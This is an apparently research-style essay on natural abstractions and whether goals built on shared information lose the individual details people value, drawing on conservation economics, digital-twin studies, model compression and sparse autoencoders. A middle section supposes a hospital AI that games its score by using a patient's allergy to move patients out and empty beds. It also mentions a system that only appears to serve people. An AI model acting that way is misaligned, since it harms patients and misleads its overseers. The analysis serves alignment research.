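The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a value function that rewards exactly the content a natural latent leaves out, and it attaches no importance to particular things as such. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds the diversity of a collection from the dissimilarity between each pair of its members. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applies the method to the world's fifteen species of crane. For a set of species S, diversity V(S) is

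V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where d(i, S without i) is the genetic distance from species i to its closest relative among the others. A species on its own gets a fixed starting value, which for cranes is 680.

Three of the cranes show how this works. The black crowned crane and the grey crowned crane are 86 units apart, and the sandhill crane is 384 units from the black crowned and 392 from the grey. Starting with the sandhill crane gives 680. Adding the grey crowned crane brings the total to 1,072, but the black crowned crane then adds only 86, its distance from the grey, for a total of 1,158. No other order gives a higher total, so this is the diversity of the three.

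If the black crowned crane dies out, diversity falls by 86, because its close relative, the grey crowned crane, survives. If the grey crowned crane dies out instead, diversity falls by 94. Losing the sandhill crane, which has no close relative in the group, reduces diversity by 392. Losing both crowned cranes reduces it by 478, much more than the sum of the two separate losses (180), because what they shared is lost too.

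Weitzman's later paper compares species to libraries. Suppose two libraries hold ten books each, five of them in common, so together they hold fifteen different books. If the unshared books are independent of one another, the natural latent over the two libraries is the five shared books, and it leaves out the other ten. If one library burns down, its five unique books are lost and diversity falls from fifteen books to ten. The five shared books survive in the other library, so an optimizer that valued only the latent would have no reason to put out the fire. Weitzman counts all fifteen books, but a second copy of a shared book adds nothing.

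Rewarding unique content does not mean protecting every unique thing, however. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, asks how to preserve the most diversity on a limited budget. If the libraries survive independently with probabilities P1 and P2, the expected number of different books that survive is

10 × P1 + 10 × P2 − 5 × P1 × P2.

The last term corrects for counting the shared books twice when both libraries survive. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, use the same model with two species and the genes they share. Suppose one library is 99% likely to survive and the other 1%, and someone can raise either probability by one percentage point for the same money. Spending it on the safe library saves 0.0995 more books on average, while spending it on the endangered one saves 0.0505. The safe library will probably preserve the shared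 books anyway, so helping the endangered one adds little beyond a small chance of saving its unique books.

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) describes the general result that the best policy is to spend the whole budget protecting a favoured group as fully as possible and leave the rest with minimal protection. The library example shows why. Giving one unit of survival probability to a single library saves ten books for certain, while splitting it evenly between the two saves 8.75 on average.

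The cranes lead to the same uncomfortable advice. The whooping crane had an estimated 35% chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years, against 1% for the sandhill crane. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill crane's chances would add more than twice as much expected diversity as the same improvement for the whooping crane, because the whooping crane has several close relatives, one of them very secure. Weitzman adds that making a safe species still safer may cost more, and that people have reasons to save whooping cranes apart from diversity, such as their beauty. Courtois and colleagues note that the calculation also leaves out how species affect one another. If two species would otherwise rank about equally and one eats the other, protecting the prey can be better because the predator benefits too.

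Weitzman adds direct benefits as a separate term. His ranking rule gives priority to projects that raise survival probability the most per dollar, weighted by how distinctive the species is and how useful or well-loved it is. The separate term matters because the diversity measure, like entropy, counts every difference as valuable. The measure was meant for choosing what to save from an existing collection. An optimizer that used it to create new things could score very well by filling a library with random strings of letters, each as different as possible from the rest.

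Weitzman also leaves open whether to measure diversity among individuals, species or ecosystems, a choice that matters as much as the choice of observables does for a natural latent. He says that at any of these levels, losing one of two identical populations does not reduce diversity. His theory therefore explains why the last copy of a book is worth saving, but not why someone would want her own copy back.

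### Copies and records

Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that information about valuable things usually spreads. People copy a good book, photograph a famous painting and sequence the genome of an endangered tree. In the discussion that produced the last-tree example, a commenter suggested that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it, because anyone who wants to predict events far away then needs to know about it. Wentworth agreed. A famous painting has only one original, but almost any large library contains a picture of it, so information about what it looks like is redundant across libraries.

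Copying can fully repair the three records, but under the strong condition one photocopy is not enough. With a hundred patient files, someone would have to write every patient's private bits into every file for the latent to keep everything. Each file would grow from 8 bits to 503, and the whole archive from 800 bits to 50,300. Duplicating only the important bits would take much less space, but someone would first have to judge which bits are important.

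Survival is less demanding than redundancy. If each copy of a book has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, a single copy lasts a century about 37% of the time. With ten copies, at least one survives about 99% of the time, if the losses are independent. *Books without Boundaries* (2015) asks which works many libraries hold, which only one holds, and whether the overlap is enough for them to survive. Hanging Together's *Safety in numbers* reports on a study by Candi Yano, an operations researcher at Berkeley, of how many copies a printed work needs. Her answer depends on how long the work must last, the acceptable risk of loss, and whether the copies circulate or sit in closed storage. Extra copies don't protect against a cause that threatens all of them, such as a single optimizer deciding that they take up too much room.

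The reply also assumes that people notice valuable things and copy them in proportion to their value. The record of conservation suggests that they often don't. Metrick and Weitzman (1994), in *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, list the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as charismatic species that get a lot of attention but face relatively little danger. Less charismatic species may have more scientific value or be at greater risk. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) describes the sand skink, a small Florida lizard whose home is disappearing under roads and buildings. Most of the money seems to go to animals that are large, furry or feathered, and the skink is none of these. Attention is therefore poor evidence of value, especially for things that few people have seen.

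Even an ample record keeps only part of what it describes. A published genome contains the order of the bases, but not the shape the wind gave the last tree or the insects that lived in its bark. If species are like books in a library, their members are more like handwritten copies than printed ones, each a little different, and one museum specimen preserves one version. Brookings' *Wanted* recommends storing DNA samples from many species and sequencing them later, as the simpler and cheaper route. With a stored sample, nobody has to decide in advance which genes matter.

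The value of a detail may appear only later. The Conversation's *Resources to save every creeping thing of the earth are limited* gives the example of wild Alaskan salmon, which return to the streams where they hatched. Salmon from different streams differ genetically, and some of these differences will allow the earlier migration that warmer water and earlier snowmelt will require. A summary of what salmon in all the streams share would leave these differences out, and so would a record made by someone who sampled one convenient stream and had no reason to think the others were different.

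Recording can also weaken the case for keeping the original. Once a hundred databases contain the last tree's genome, the sequence is a natural latent over the databases and remains one after somebody fells the tree. Weitzman's measure would show little loss if people could grow a genetically identical tree from the record. Cohen's conservative would still object, because she wanted that tree. The gap between record and original is wider for a person. A complete set of letters, photographs and medical scans might let a machine imitate a dead woman convincingly, and her husband could be grateful for the imitation without thinking she was back.

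Things that nobody has recorded have no such protection. Brookings estimates that species are disappearing at perhaps 100 to 200 times the prehistoric rate, and a species that dies out before anyone sequences it is lost forever without our having really known it. People can want undiscovered species to survive without being able to name any of them, but when one disappears, no database changes and nobody complains. If an optimizer drained the only stream with early-migrating salmon before anyone had sampled them, every existing record about salmon would be as accurate as before.

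## What trained models lose about rare cases and individuals

A model can't learn about salmon that nobody sampled, but researchers can test whether trained models keep the rare and individual details in their training data. No direct test on natural latents seems to exist. Such a test would use data with a known natural latent, such as thousands of sets of records in which the records in a set share a code and each record has its own private bits. Researchers would train a network on this data and check which bits they could read from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

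Published experiments measure related things: how well language models predict particular people, how much rare knowledge survives when engineers shrink a model, and how often interpretability tools find rare concepts. Most of them classify details by rarity, whereas a natural latent keeps or drops a detail depending on how many parts of a system reveal it. For example, a summary of what a city's households share one evening would include a city-wide power cut, because any household reveals it, even though such power cuts are rare. The summary would leave out whether one household's kettle is on, although that is an everyday fact.

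### Predicting one person's answers

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about a real person to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by giving GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83.

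| What the model receives | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who give higher answers. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

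Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's real answers. Suppose one person rates her lack of control over her life as 2 out of 7 and another rates hers as 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

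A forecaster who knows little about a person does best by guessing near the typical answer, so some flattening is sensible. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error would have a standard deviation only a fifth as large as that of the real answers. But such predictions are misleading as a description of people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so an optimizer that relied on them would underestimate how much people differ.

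The twins also got group averages wrong by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error from estimating each average by asking ten random people. A natural latent over two large batches of people would have kept those averages, so this loss comes from the language model, not from abstraction itself.

The model's input included about 128,000 characters on each person, but the twins' answers were still closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the people's own (0.252). A summary a tenth as long worked about as well. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but no version exceeded a correlation of 0.232. The loss therefore seems to come largely from how the models used the information, although 500 old answers may be of little use for predicting answers to some of the new questions.

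Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) obtained better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 American adults, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys. The simulations answered core questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, without access to the person's own answers to them.

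| Source of the answers | Share that match the person's |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation with the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation with interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people do not always answer the same way twice. The original version of the study reported a "relative accuracy" of 85%, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the same measure, so 85% is further from a copy of the person than it sounds. The best simulations in the table close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

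These results also reverse one of Peng and colleagues' findings. With demographic facts alone, a simulation agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The two studies differ in their models, inputs and questions. The General Social Survey questions cover broad attitudes, which a long interview is likely to reveal, while Peng and colleagues' outcomes included many unfamiliar tasks.

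Much of what the interviews contributed was redundant in roughly the sense that natural latents require. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, preserving about three-quarters of their gain over simulations based on demographic facts. A person's attitudes show in most parts of a long conversation. Questions about attitudes would not test whether a simulation had kept something she mentioned once, such as the afternoon when she forgave her father.

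Park and colleagues also traced some of the remaining loss to usable information about participants that a model was given but missed. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights, matched 69.0% of participants' answers when it received their interviews and surveys. After further training on other participants' answers to the same questions, it matched 75.2% with the same inputs.

The richer data did not improve predictions in five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. People's choices were stable, with a correlation of 0.90 after two weeks, so there were individual differences to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 when every prediction was the sample average. The lowest error, 0.24, came from a fine-tuned model that lost most of the differences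 between people by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act under real incentives. If so, part of the loss comes from the data.

A 2026 follow-up, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tests whether models can fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would, given either text the person wrote or the person's actual trait scores. Average error was low, but models often stayed close to what they would guess for people in general. The clearest exceptions came from GPT-4, and only on some traits. The study also looks separately at people with unusually high or low scores, because a typical guess is close for most people but fails for them.

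### What compression forgets

Engineers often compress a trained model so that it takes less computation to run. Quantization stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision, and pruning deletes some weights or whole layers. Compressed models are convenient for studying what gets lost, because researchers can ask the original and the smaller version the same questions.

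*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) was an early attempt to find what image classifiers lose when they are pruned. It compared a group of full networks with a group of pruned ones and recorded the label each group chose most often for every image. An image is a "pruning identified exemplar" if the two labels differ, for example if most full networks label a photograph "tractor" and most pruned ones label it "car". The method can find these images without correct labels.

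Later results conflict on how compression affects different groups. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hooker and others in which compression consistently increased errors on underrepresented groups, as well as studies in which moderate quantization made models fairer.

For language models, the size of the loss depends on the test. *UniComp* (2026) reports that quantized models kept over 97% of their score on multiple-choice knowledge tests. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. Recalling an answer without a list of options can be much harder. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which some pruning methods removed over 97% of a model's accuracy on factual questions, while its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts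 ordinary text, stayed reasonable. Like the scores based on a natural latent, perplexity can look good even after a model has lost facts.

Studies also disagree about whether compression harms recall of rare facts more than common ones. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that heavy pruning reduced knowledge specific to particular roles more steeply than broad academic knowledge, while quantization reduced it only slightly more. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how well known their subjects are. They tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the compressed models usually kept a larger share of rare facts than of famous ones. When they removed 5% of one model's layers, it lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. The pattern was less consistent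 on a second set of questions.

The proportion of accuracy that a compressed model keeps can mislead when the full model got few answers right. Suppose a full model answers 10 of 100 obscure questions correctly, and its compressed version keeps 7 of those and gets 2 new ones right by luck. Its accuracy is 90% of the original, although it has lost 3 of the 10 facts. The obscure questions that a model gets right may also be the ones that are easy to guess, and a compressed model can still guess them correctly without remembering the fact. The lower loss rate that Wu and colleagues found for obscure subjects avoids the problem of lucky new answers, but it may still be affected by easy guesses.

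Most of the obscure facts were missing before compression. The full Llama model answered 26% of the PopQA questions correctly, and its accuracy on obscure and moderately well-known subjects was about 30 percentage points below its accuracy on famous ones. Such facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data, or the model may have been too small to keep them. Comparing full and compressed models cannot distinguish these causes. Larger models may do better, and Wu and colleagues warn against extending their findings to such models.

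Mild compression still does damage that overall scores don't show. At settings that appeared nearly harmless on standard measures, 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers became wrong, and the models often remained fairly confident in the new answers. In a test of gender stereotypes, one quantization raised the preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 percentage points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women, so the overall figure barely moved.

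### Rare concepts and the tools that look for them

To point a goal at a concept inside a network, researchers first have to find the concept, and sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this. They describe each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. Researchers knew by 2024 that sparse autoencoders handled rare concepts poorly, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed specialized autoencoders for them.

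The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary limits how many features it can learn. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that they can check which ones an autoencoder finds. They recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for real language models are always smaller than the unknown number of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this set-up and assumes that such a dictionary learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and misses the rarer three-quarters.

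A sparse autoencoder can miss most of the features in its data even when its dictionary has room for all of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built data from 3,200 known features, some active in about one sample in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 dictionary entries. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Yet all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as reasonable reconstruction.

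The reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has learned rare features, because those features contribute so little activity. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all activity, so an autoencoder that ignored the other 57% would lose very little of its score.

Rarity only partly explains why autoencoders miss features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. The features were present in the data by construction, so the failure comes from the autoencoders. Standard tests might not expose it, because on activations from real language models, autoencoders with partly random, frozen components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability.

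*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the bias against rare features. Ordinary training corrects a feature only when it is active, so the average correction is proportional to the feature's frequency. Under the simplifying assumptions of the paper's theorem, if the most common feature is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, the rarest feature's error takes at least 800 times as long to shrink by the same fraction. The paper's method divides out the frequency, so rare and common features are learned at the same rate. On artificial data with one dictionary entry per feature, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than every other method tested.

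The improvement on a real model was smaller. Vafaii and colleagues used activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, to measure how well a single feature could identify a concept across 113 classification tasks. As the dictionary grew from about 16,000 entries to 524,000, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while two standard types of dictionary gained about 0.6 percentage points. The tasks did not single out rare concepts, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

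A larger autoencoder dictionary does not always match human concepts better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people have labelled in images, and finds that the quality of the match depends on how often the concept occurs. One type of autoencoder matched best with 512 entries and worse with more, while another improved up to 2,048. Even an untrained autoencoder scores higher with a larger dictionary, because more entries give more chances of a lucky match, so the comparison subtracts that effect.

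### What a model stores and what its goal contains

A model can store facts that are missing from a dictionary of its features. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet a dictionary with 34 million entries contained features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model had stored the rest in some form that the dictionary did not isolate. Training favors storing such facts because language models learn by predicting text, and a rare fact helps to predict the few passages that mention it.

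A model can also know details that its goal leaves out. Suppose an AI manages the hospital ward and has read every patient's file. It knows that the second patient is allergic to penicillin, but its goal is to improve a latent variable that the files share, such as how well the ward has controlled its infection. The allergy affects the AI's predictions but doesn't count toward its score. If empty beds also raised the score, the AI might use the allergy to predict which patients would stay longest and send them elsewhere. A more capable model would remember more about each patient, but its goal would leave out just as much.

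The theorem about mediators allows activations that contain a natural latent to contain much more. A researcher who extracts only the natural latent and connects the goal to it leaves out the rest, including any information the network has about a particular person. The digital twins also made little use of the details available to them, but they had no goals, so the parallel is only partial.

Tests of memory are weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that has forgotten a fact might still look it up, and its goal could refer to "whatever this patient's file lists under allergies" even if it never memorized the file. It is also possible for a model to remember every file perfectly and have a goal that refers to none of them.

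## Whether human values depend only on shared information

A goal that refers to nobody's file costs nothing if human values never depend on what only one file contains. That sounds plainly false of a penicillin allergy, but there is a serious argument for something close to it:

1. People value things through concepts, and human minds are too small for those concepts to list every detail of what people value.
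2. The concepts are natural abstractions.
3. What people value is therefore a function of natural latents.
4. An optimizer that tracks those latents therefore loses nothing that anyone values.

Wentworth has argued for the first two steps. Anyone who wants to use his work to answer the worry about dropped detail has to add the other two.

### The case for shared information

Wentworth explained the first step in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan's 2022 podcast interview with him. He said the inputs to a person's values are variables in that person's model of the world, and those variables describe large, simple things. For example, people care about a water bottle rather than its particles. The bottle contains a vast number of particles, but because it is solid, six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe whether the lid is open.

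In support of the second step, Wentworth argues that noise wipes out most of the information about any small region before it gets far, and that natural abstractions are the part that survives. They are relevant to many things in many places, so he expects them to matter to whatever a particular agent cares about. In the interview he explained this using utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Most things in a large world are far from any given place, so most utility functions are mostly about distant things. Averaging over many utility functions therefore picks out the natural abstractions.

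But an average of many people's values can hide what most of those people value. Suppose each of 1,000 people picks one of the 8 bits in one of the ward's hundred files at random and cares only about that bit. About 125 people will care about each bit of the code and only one or two about any given private bit, so a poll would rank the code far above the private bits. Yet about 625 of the 1,000 people care about a private bit. Wentworth's claim can be true of such a ward even though an optimizer that pursues only the code ignores what those 625 people want.

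### How confident Wentworth is

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI that shares human values without any special method. He argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from a jumble of rules of thumb. Trees are a jumble too, he points out, but "tree" is still a natural abstraction because it summarizes the information about one tree that is relevant to distant trees. "Human" summarizes people in the same way, and he expects humans to have values much as trees have branching patterns. He put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values if trained to predict, meaning one that a researcher could easily point to, such as a few neurons.

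Wentworth was less hopeful about the next step, in which engineers would train the system on data about what people want. Such data is always an imperfect proxy. The system might score well by using the model of human values it already had, instead of learning the quirks of how people collected the data. That requires data good enough to favour human values over other targets but too noisy to reveal the quirks, and he warned that such data may not exist. He gave this step a 10% to 20% chance of working, and the whole path about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term. He considered success close to the best possible case, because the AI could design its successors without magnifying an error in its values. But nobody could be sure that the approach had worked, and the failure he most expected was a system that only appeared to do what people wanted.

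*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a survey of the arguments, later reported the 70% as a probability about human values. Wentworth replied that it had concerned the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and that he now put it at 85% or more. He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures. He had originally written about an embedding of human values, without separating values from their inputs, so the 70% and the 85% may not measure quite the same thing.

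In the discussion of *People who want different things might make different abstractions*, one participant pointed out that two people with different tastes still share the concept of food, and can agree that each prefers what tastes good to them. They have the same inputs but different preferences. Wentworth's higher figure applies to concepts like "food", not to what each person wants to eat.

### What a small mind keeps

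People can hold only so much in mind, but that does not restrict them to shared information. A dog's owner may know that it sleeps on the third stair but have no idea what the average dog weighs. Wentworth told Filan that the things he cares about include windows, trees and "my pants". His pants are a large and fairly simple object, but nobody could learn whether they have a hole in the pocket by examining other pairs. The argument from limited minds shows only that people value things that are easy to describe, and information about such things need not be available in many places.

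In *The conversation*, a published exchange with Wentworth about whether natural abstractions depend on one's goals, the alignment researcher Martín Soto argued that pressure is a useful summary of a gas but doesn't help someone who cares about the position of one particular particle. Wentworth answered that people cannot freely choose which features to track. Chaos soon makes the particle's position unpredictable without extremely precise measurements, he said, so no other summary would help such a person more than pressure, temperature and volume.

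This answer works for a gas because its details don't last, but many of the details people care about do. A file can keep the same allergy record for decades, and a person can remember a childhood address for life. Someone who learns such a detail today can predict it next year, act on it and protect it. People therefore have much more reason to want to protect the allergy record than the position of one molecule.

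### Concepts that depend on who uses them

In the 2021 online discussion that produced the example of the last tree, a commenter objected to the second step of the argument, that human concepts are natural. The commenter argued that a human concept can be recovered as a natural abstraction only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on the history of the people who use it. "Tree" probably passes this test. "Justice" may have a core that any group of cooperating agents would discover, but human ideas of justice also depend on our social instincts, which are complicated and came from an evolutionary history that could have gone differently. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's exchange with Soto raised a similar doubt about culture, asking whether anyone but a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal.

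Wentworth's comparison with trees suggests a reply. Human instincts are widely shared now, even though accidents produced them. Any large batch of people provides evidence about how humans react to unfairness, and any large batch of observant Jews provides evidence about which animals are kosher. An AI that has to predict people will therefore learn both concepts, even though an alien studying a planet without people would not. The reply succeeds because it treats people as the observables. A natural latent over large batches of people contains what the batches have in common, so it would include that parents love their own children, but not which children are whose.

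The commenter also asked what happens when a natural summary is too large for a mind to hold. Lossless compression does not depend on anyone's goals, but the best lossy compression does. Suppose the ward's staff can each remember only one bit of the 3-bit code. The person who looks after visitors will remember the bit that shows whether the infection spreads through the air, and the person who manages the drug budget will remember the bit that shows whether a cheap drug cures it. Neither bit is a natural latent over the three records, because the other two bits of the code still appear in every record, which makes the mediation error 4 bits.

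This does not refute the third step, that values are a function of natural latents. Each person's remembered bit is still a function of the code, so an optimizer that tracked the whole code would preserve what both people care about. The objection is a bigger problem for the plan of finding human concepts inside a machine, since a machine that compresses for its own tasks may keep a bit that no person needs. It also shows how a limited mind can end up with private information. A nurse who can remember only three bits, and who looks after the second patient, will give up one bit of the code to remember the allergy.

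The abstractions a system forms depend on its senses as well as its goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction, one can build a system whose senses keep it from forming that abstraction. People born with much blurrier senses would lack many concepts that now seem obvious. Wentworth accepted in his exchange with Soto that abstractions depend on what an observer can detect, but he expects this dependence to fade in capable minds. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they can build thermal cameras. An agent that does not know in advance what it will need, like a player who learns how to win a game only near the end, has reason to acquire many abstractions and keep learning new ones.

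Wentworth added that such an AI would probably already track most general properties of humans, "as opposed to properties of specific humans", which are more local. This isn't enough for the defence, because an AI that *could* learn what is special about one patient need not have a goal that includes it. Charlie Steiner also argues in *Take 5* that both humans and machine learning may not search hard enough to find the best abstractions. A neural network that has found one way to solve a problem gets no higher score for finding another, so it may keep a concept that works well enough but isn't the best.

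### Blackwell's theorem

Even if every human concept is natural, human values might not depend only on natural latents. Whether they do is a question about decisions, and the statistician David Blackwell proved the relevant theorem in the early 1950s.

A signal is anything observable whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. A signal B is a *garbling* of a signal A if someone who sees only A could produce B, perhaps with the help of coin tosses. For example, a smudged note of someone's height is a garbling of the measurement. By Blackwell's theorem, A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs, if and only if B is a garbling of A. So if B is a garbling of A but A is not a garbling of B, a person does strictly worse with B than with A in some decision problem.

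An exact natural latent is a garbling of the full state, because anyone who knows the observables can work it out. The full state is not a garbling of the latent unless the latent drops nothing. So whenever there is dropped detail, there is a decision for which the latent is not enough. The three records give examples, with a payoff of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one:

| Decision | Average payoff from seeing only the code | Average payoff from seeing the records |
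|---|---|---|
| Choose the treatment for the infection | 1 | 1 |
| Choose a safe drug for the second patient | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guess whether the clerk's pen smudged | 0.5 | 1 |

Blackwell's theorem is about someone who acts on limited information. The optimizer may have read every record, but if its goal refers only to the code, the same gap remains, because the safe prescription and the fatal one score the same under that goal.

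The theorem means that nobody can prove the third step from information theory alone. But because it allows any payoffs, and a person could care about smudges, it counts equally against every summary that drops anything, even one that drops only the smudge. It is more useful to ask which rows of the table human values resemble. Someone who cares only about average well-being makes decisions like those in the first row, while a doctor, a dog's owner and Cohen's conservative make decisions like those in the second.

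### Referring to details that nobody knows

The best reply on behalf of natural abstractions is that people can refer to something without knowing what it contains. In *The conversation*, Wentworth gives the example of a tree species' genome. Long before anyone could sequence DNA, people could work out that something carried the information that makes trees of one species so alike. Biologists eventually identified DNA as the carrier, and it then took most of a century to read the sequence. Realizing that a latent exists is therefore different from knowing its value. He makes the same point about wood in the discussion of the last tree. When people first saw through a microscope that wood consists of cells, they took this as a new fact about trees, not as evidence that the things they had been calling trees were something else.

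Applied to values, this means that a short wish can cover any number of details that nobody has listed. A daughter may want her mother's memories to survive an operation. Her wish uses only common concepts, which a machine could learn from any large group of people, but it covers the afternoon when the mother forgave her own father, even if the daughter has never heard about it. Similarly, a wish that no patient feel terror during surgery covers a particular patient's three minutes of terror, even if the person who holds the wish doesn't know about them.

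The short wish answers one version of the objection, which is that values cannot depend on private details because no mind could contain them all. But it does not support the third step, which requires shared information to settle whether people's values are satisfied, and not just to supply the concepts they use to express them. The comparison with trees fails here. Any moderately large sample of trees reveals the genome of the species, so the genome that people referred to without knowing it was itself a natural latent. What one mother remembers is not a natural latent over people, even though the concept of memory is.

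The three records show the size of the gap. Suppose the wish is "record 2 still contains what it contained yesterday". Anyone can understand this without opening the record. If an optimizer redraws the record's 5 private bits, the optimizer's score stays the same, but the wish has only a 1/32 chance of coming true. With 50 private bits, the wording of the wish would be the same, but the chance would be below one in 10^15.

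The optimizer's score could therefore depend on either the concept or the details. If the goal is only that people have memories of the usual kind, a machine can achieve it by giving the mother typical memories. If the goal compares her memories before and after the operation, the score depends on private details, and the goal is no longer a function of a natural latent over people. It still needs the shared concept to determine which details count as memories. A summary that someone builds around a stated value of this kind would keep those details, but it would have to give up the requirement that each part reveal them.

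An optimizer does not always have to know the details it protects. A bank can keep a sealed letter safe for fifty years without opening it, and a surgeon can avoid damaging memories she knows nothing about by leaving the tissue alone. A computer can check that a long file has not changed by comparing a short code calculated from it, without anyone reading the file. These methods work as long as the thing can stay as it is, but someone restoring a burnt letter needs to know what it said. A powerful optimizer would find many occasions to rebuild things, and to repair or rebuild something people value, it would need either the details or a faithful copy of them.

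The edges of concepts are also a problem. Wentworth told Filan that words refer to clusters of similar things, without clean boundaries. People once classed whales as fish because the two share many properties. Once biologists could read genetic code, classing whales as mammals became more useful for most purposes. The survival of someone's memories has similar edges. The mother might keep every fact but lose the feelings that came with it, or a machine might hold a perfect transcript of what she could recall. People learned the concept from ordinary forgetting and ageing, which rarely force a decision about such cases. An optimizer would look for the easiest state to reach that still counted as survival, and that state is likely to be near an edge.

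One could try to avoid these difficulties with one broad wish, such as that each person should have whatever matters to them. The food example has the same form, since people who disagree about what tastes good can still agree that everyone should have food they like. The broad wish is probably the most general value that one can express in shared concepts, and it covers the owner's dog, the daughter's mother and Cohen's old table. But it makes the score depend on more private information than any narrower wish would, because a machine would have to find out both what matters to each person and whether they have it.

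### Too many summaries

Another defence is that the details are shared too, but among different observables. The mother's memories are private if the observables are people, but her brain on Monday and her brain on Tuesday both contain nearly all of those memories, so a natural latent over these two observables would include them. In the interview, Filan raised the example of a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction. Wentworth answered that only a narrow cone of air carries the episode, so the episode is a natural abstraction that belongs to the cone. The allergy could likewise be a natural abstraction that belongs to one patient's file over many years. On this view, every lasting detail is included in some latent, and human values are a function of all the latents together.

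This saves the third step but weakens it. The clerk's smudge also stays in the file from year to year. If every lasting detail belongs to some natural latent, then "values depend only on natural latents" excludes little more than details such as the position of a molecule, which nobody thought mattered. The fourth step, that an optimizer tracking the latents loses nothing, now requires the optimizer to track all of them or to know which ones to track.

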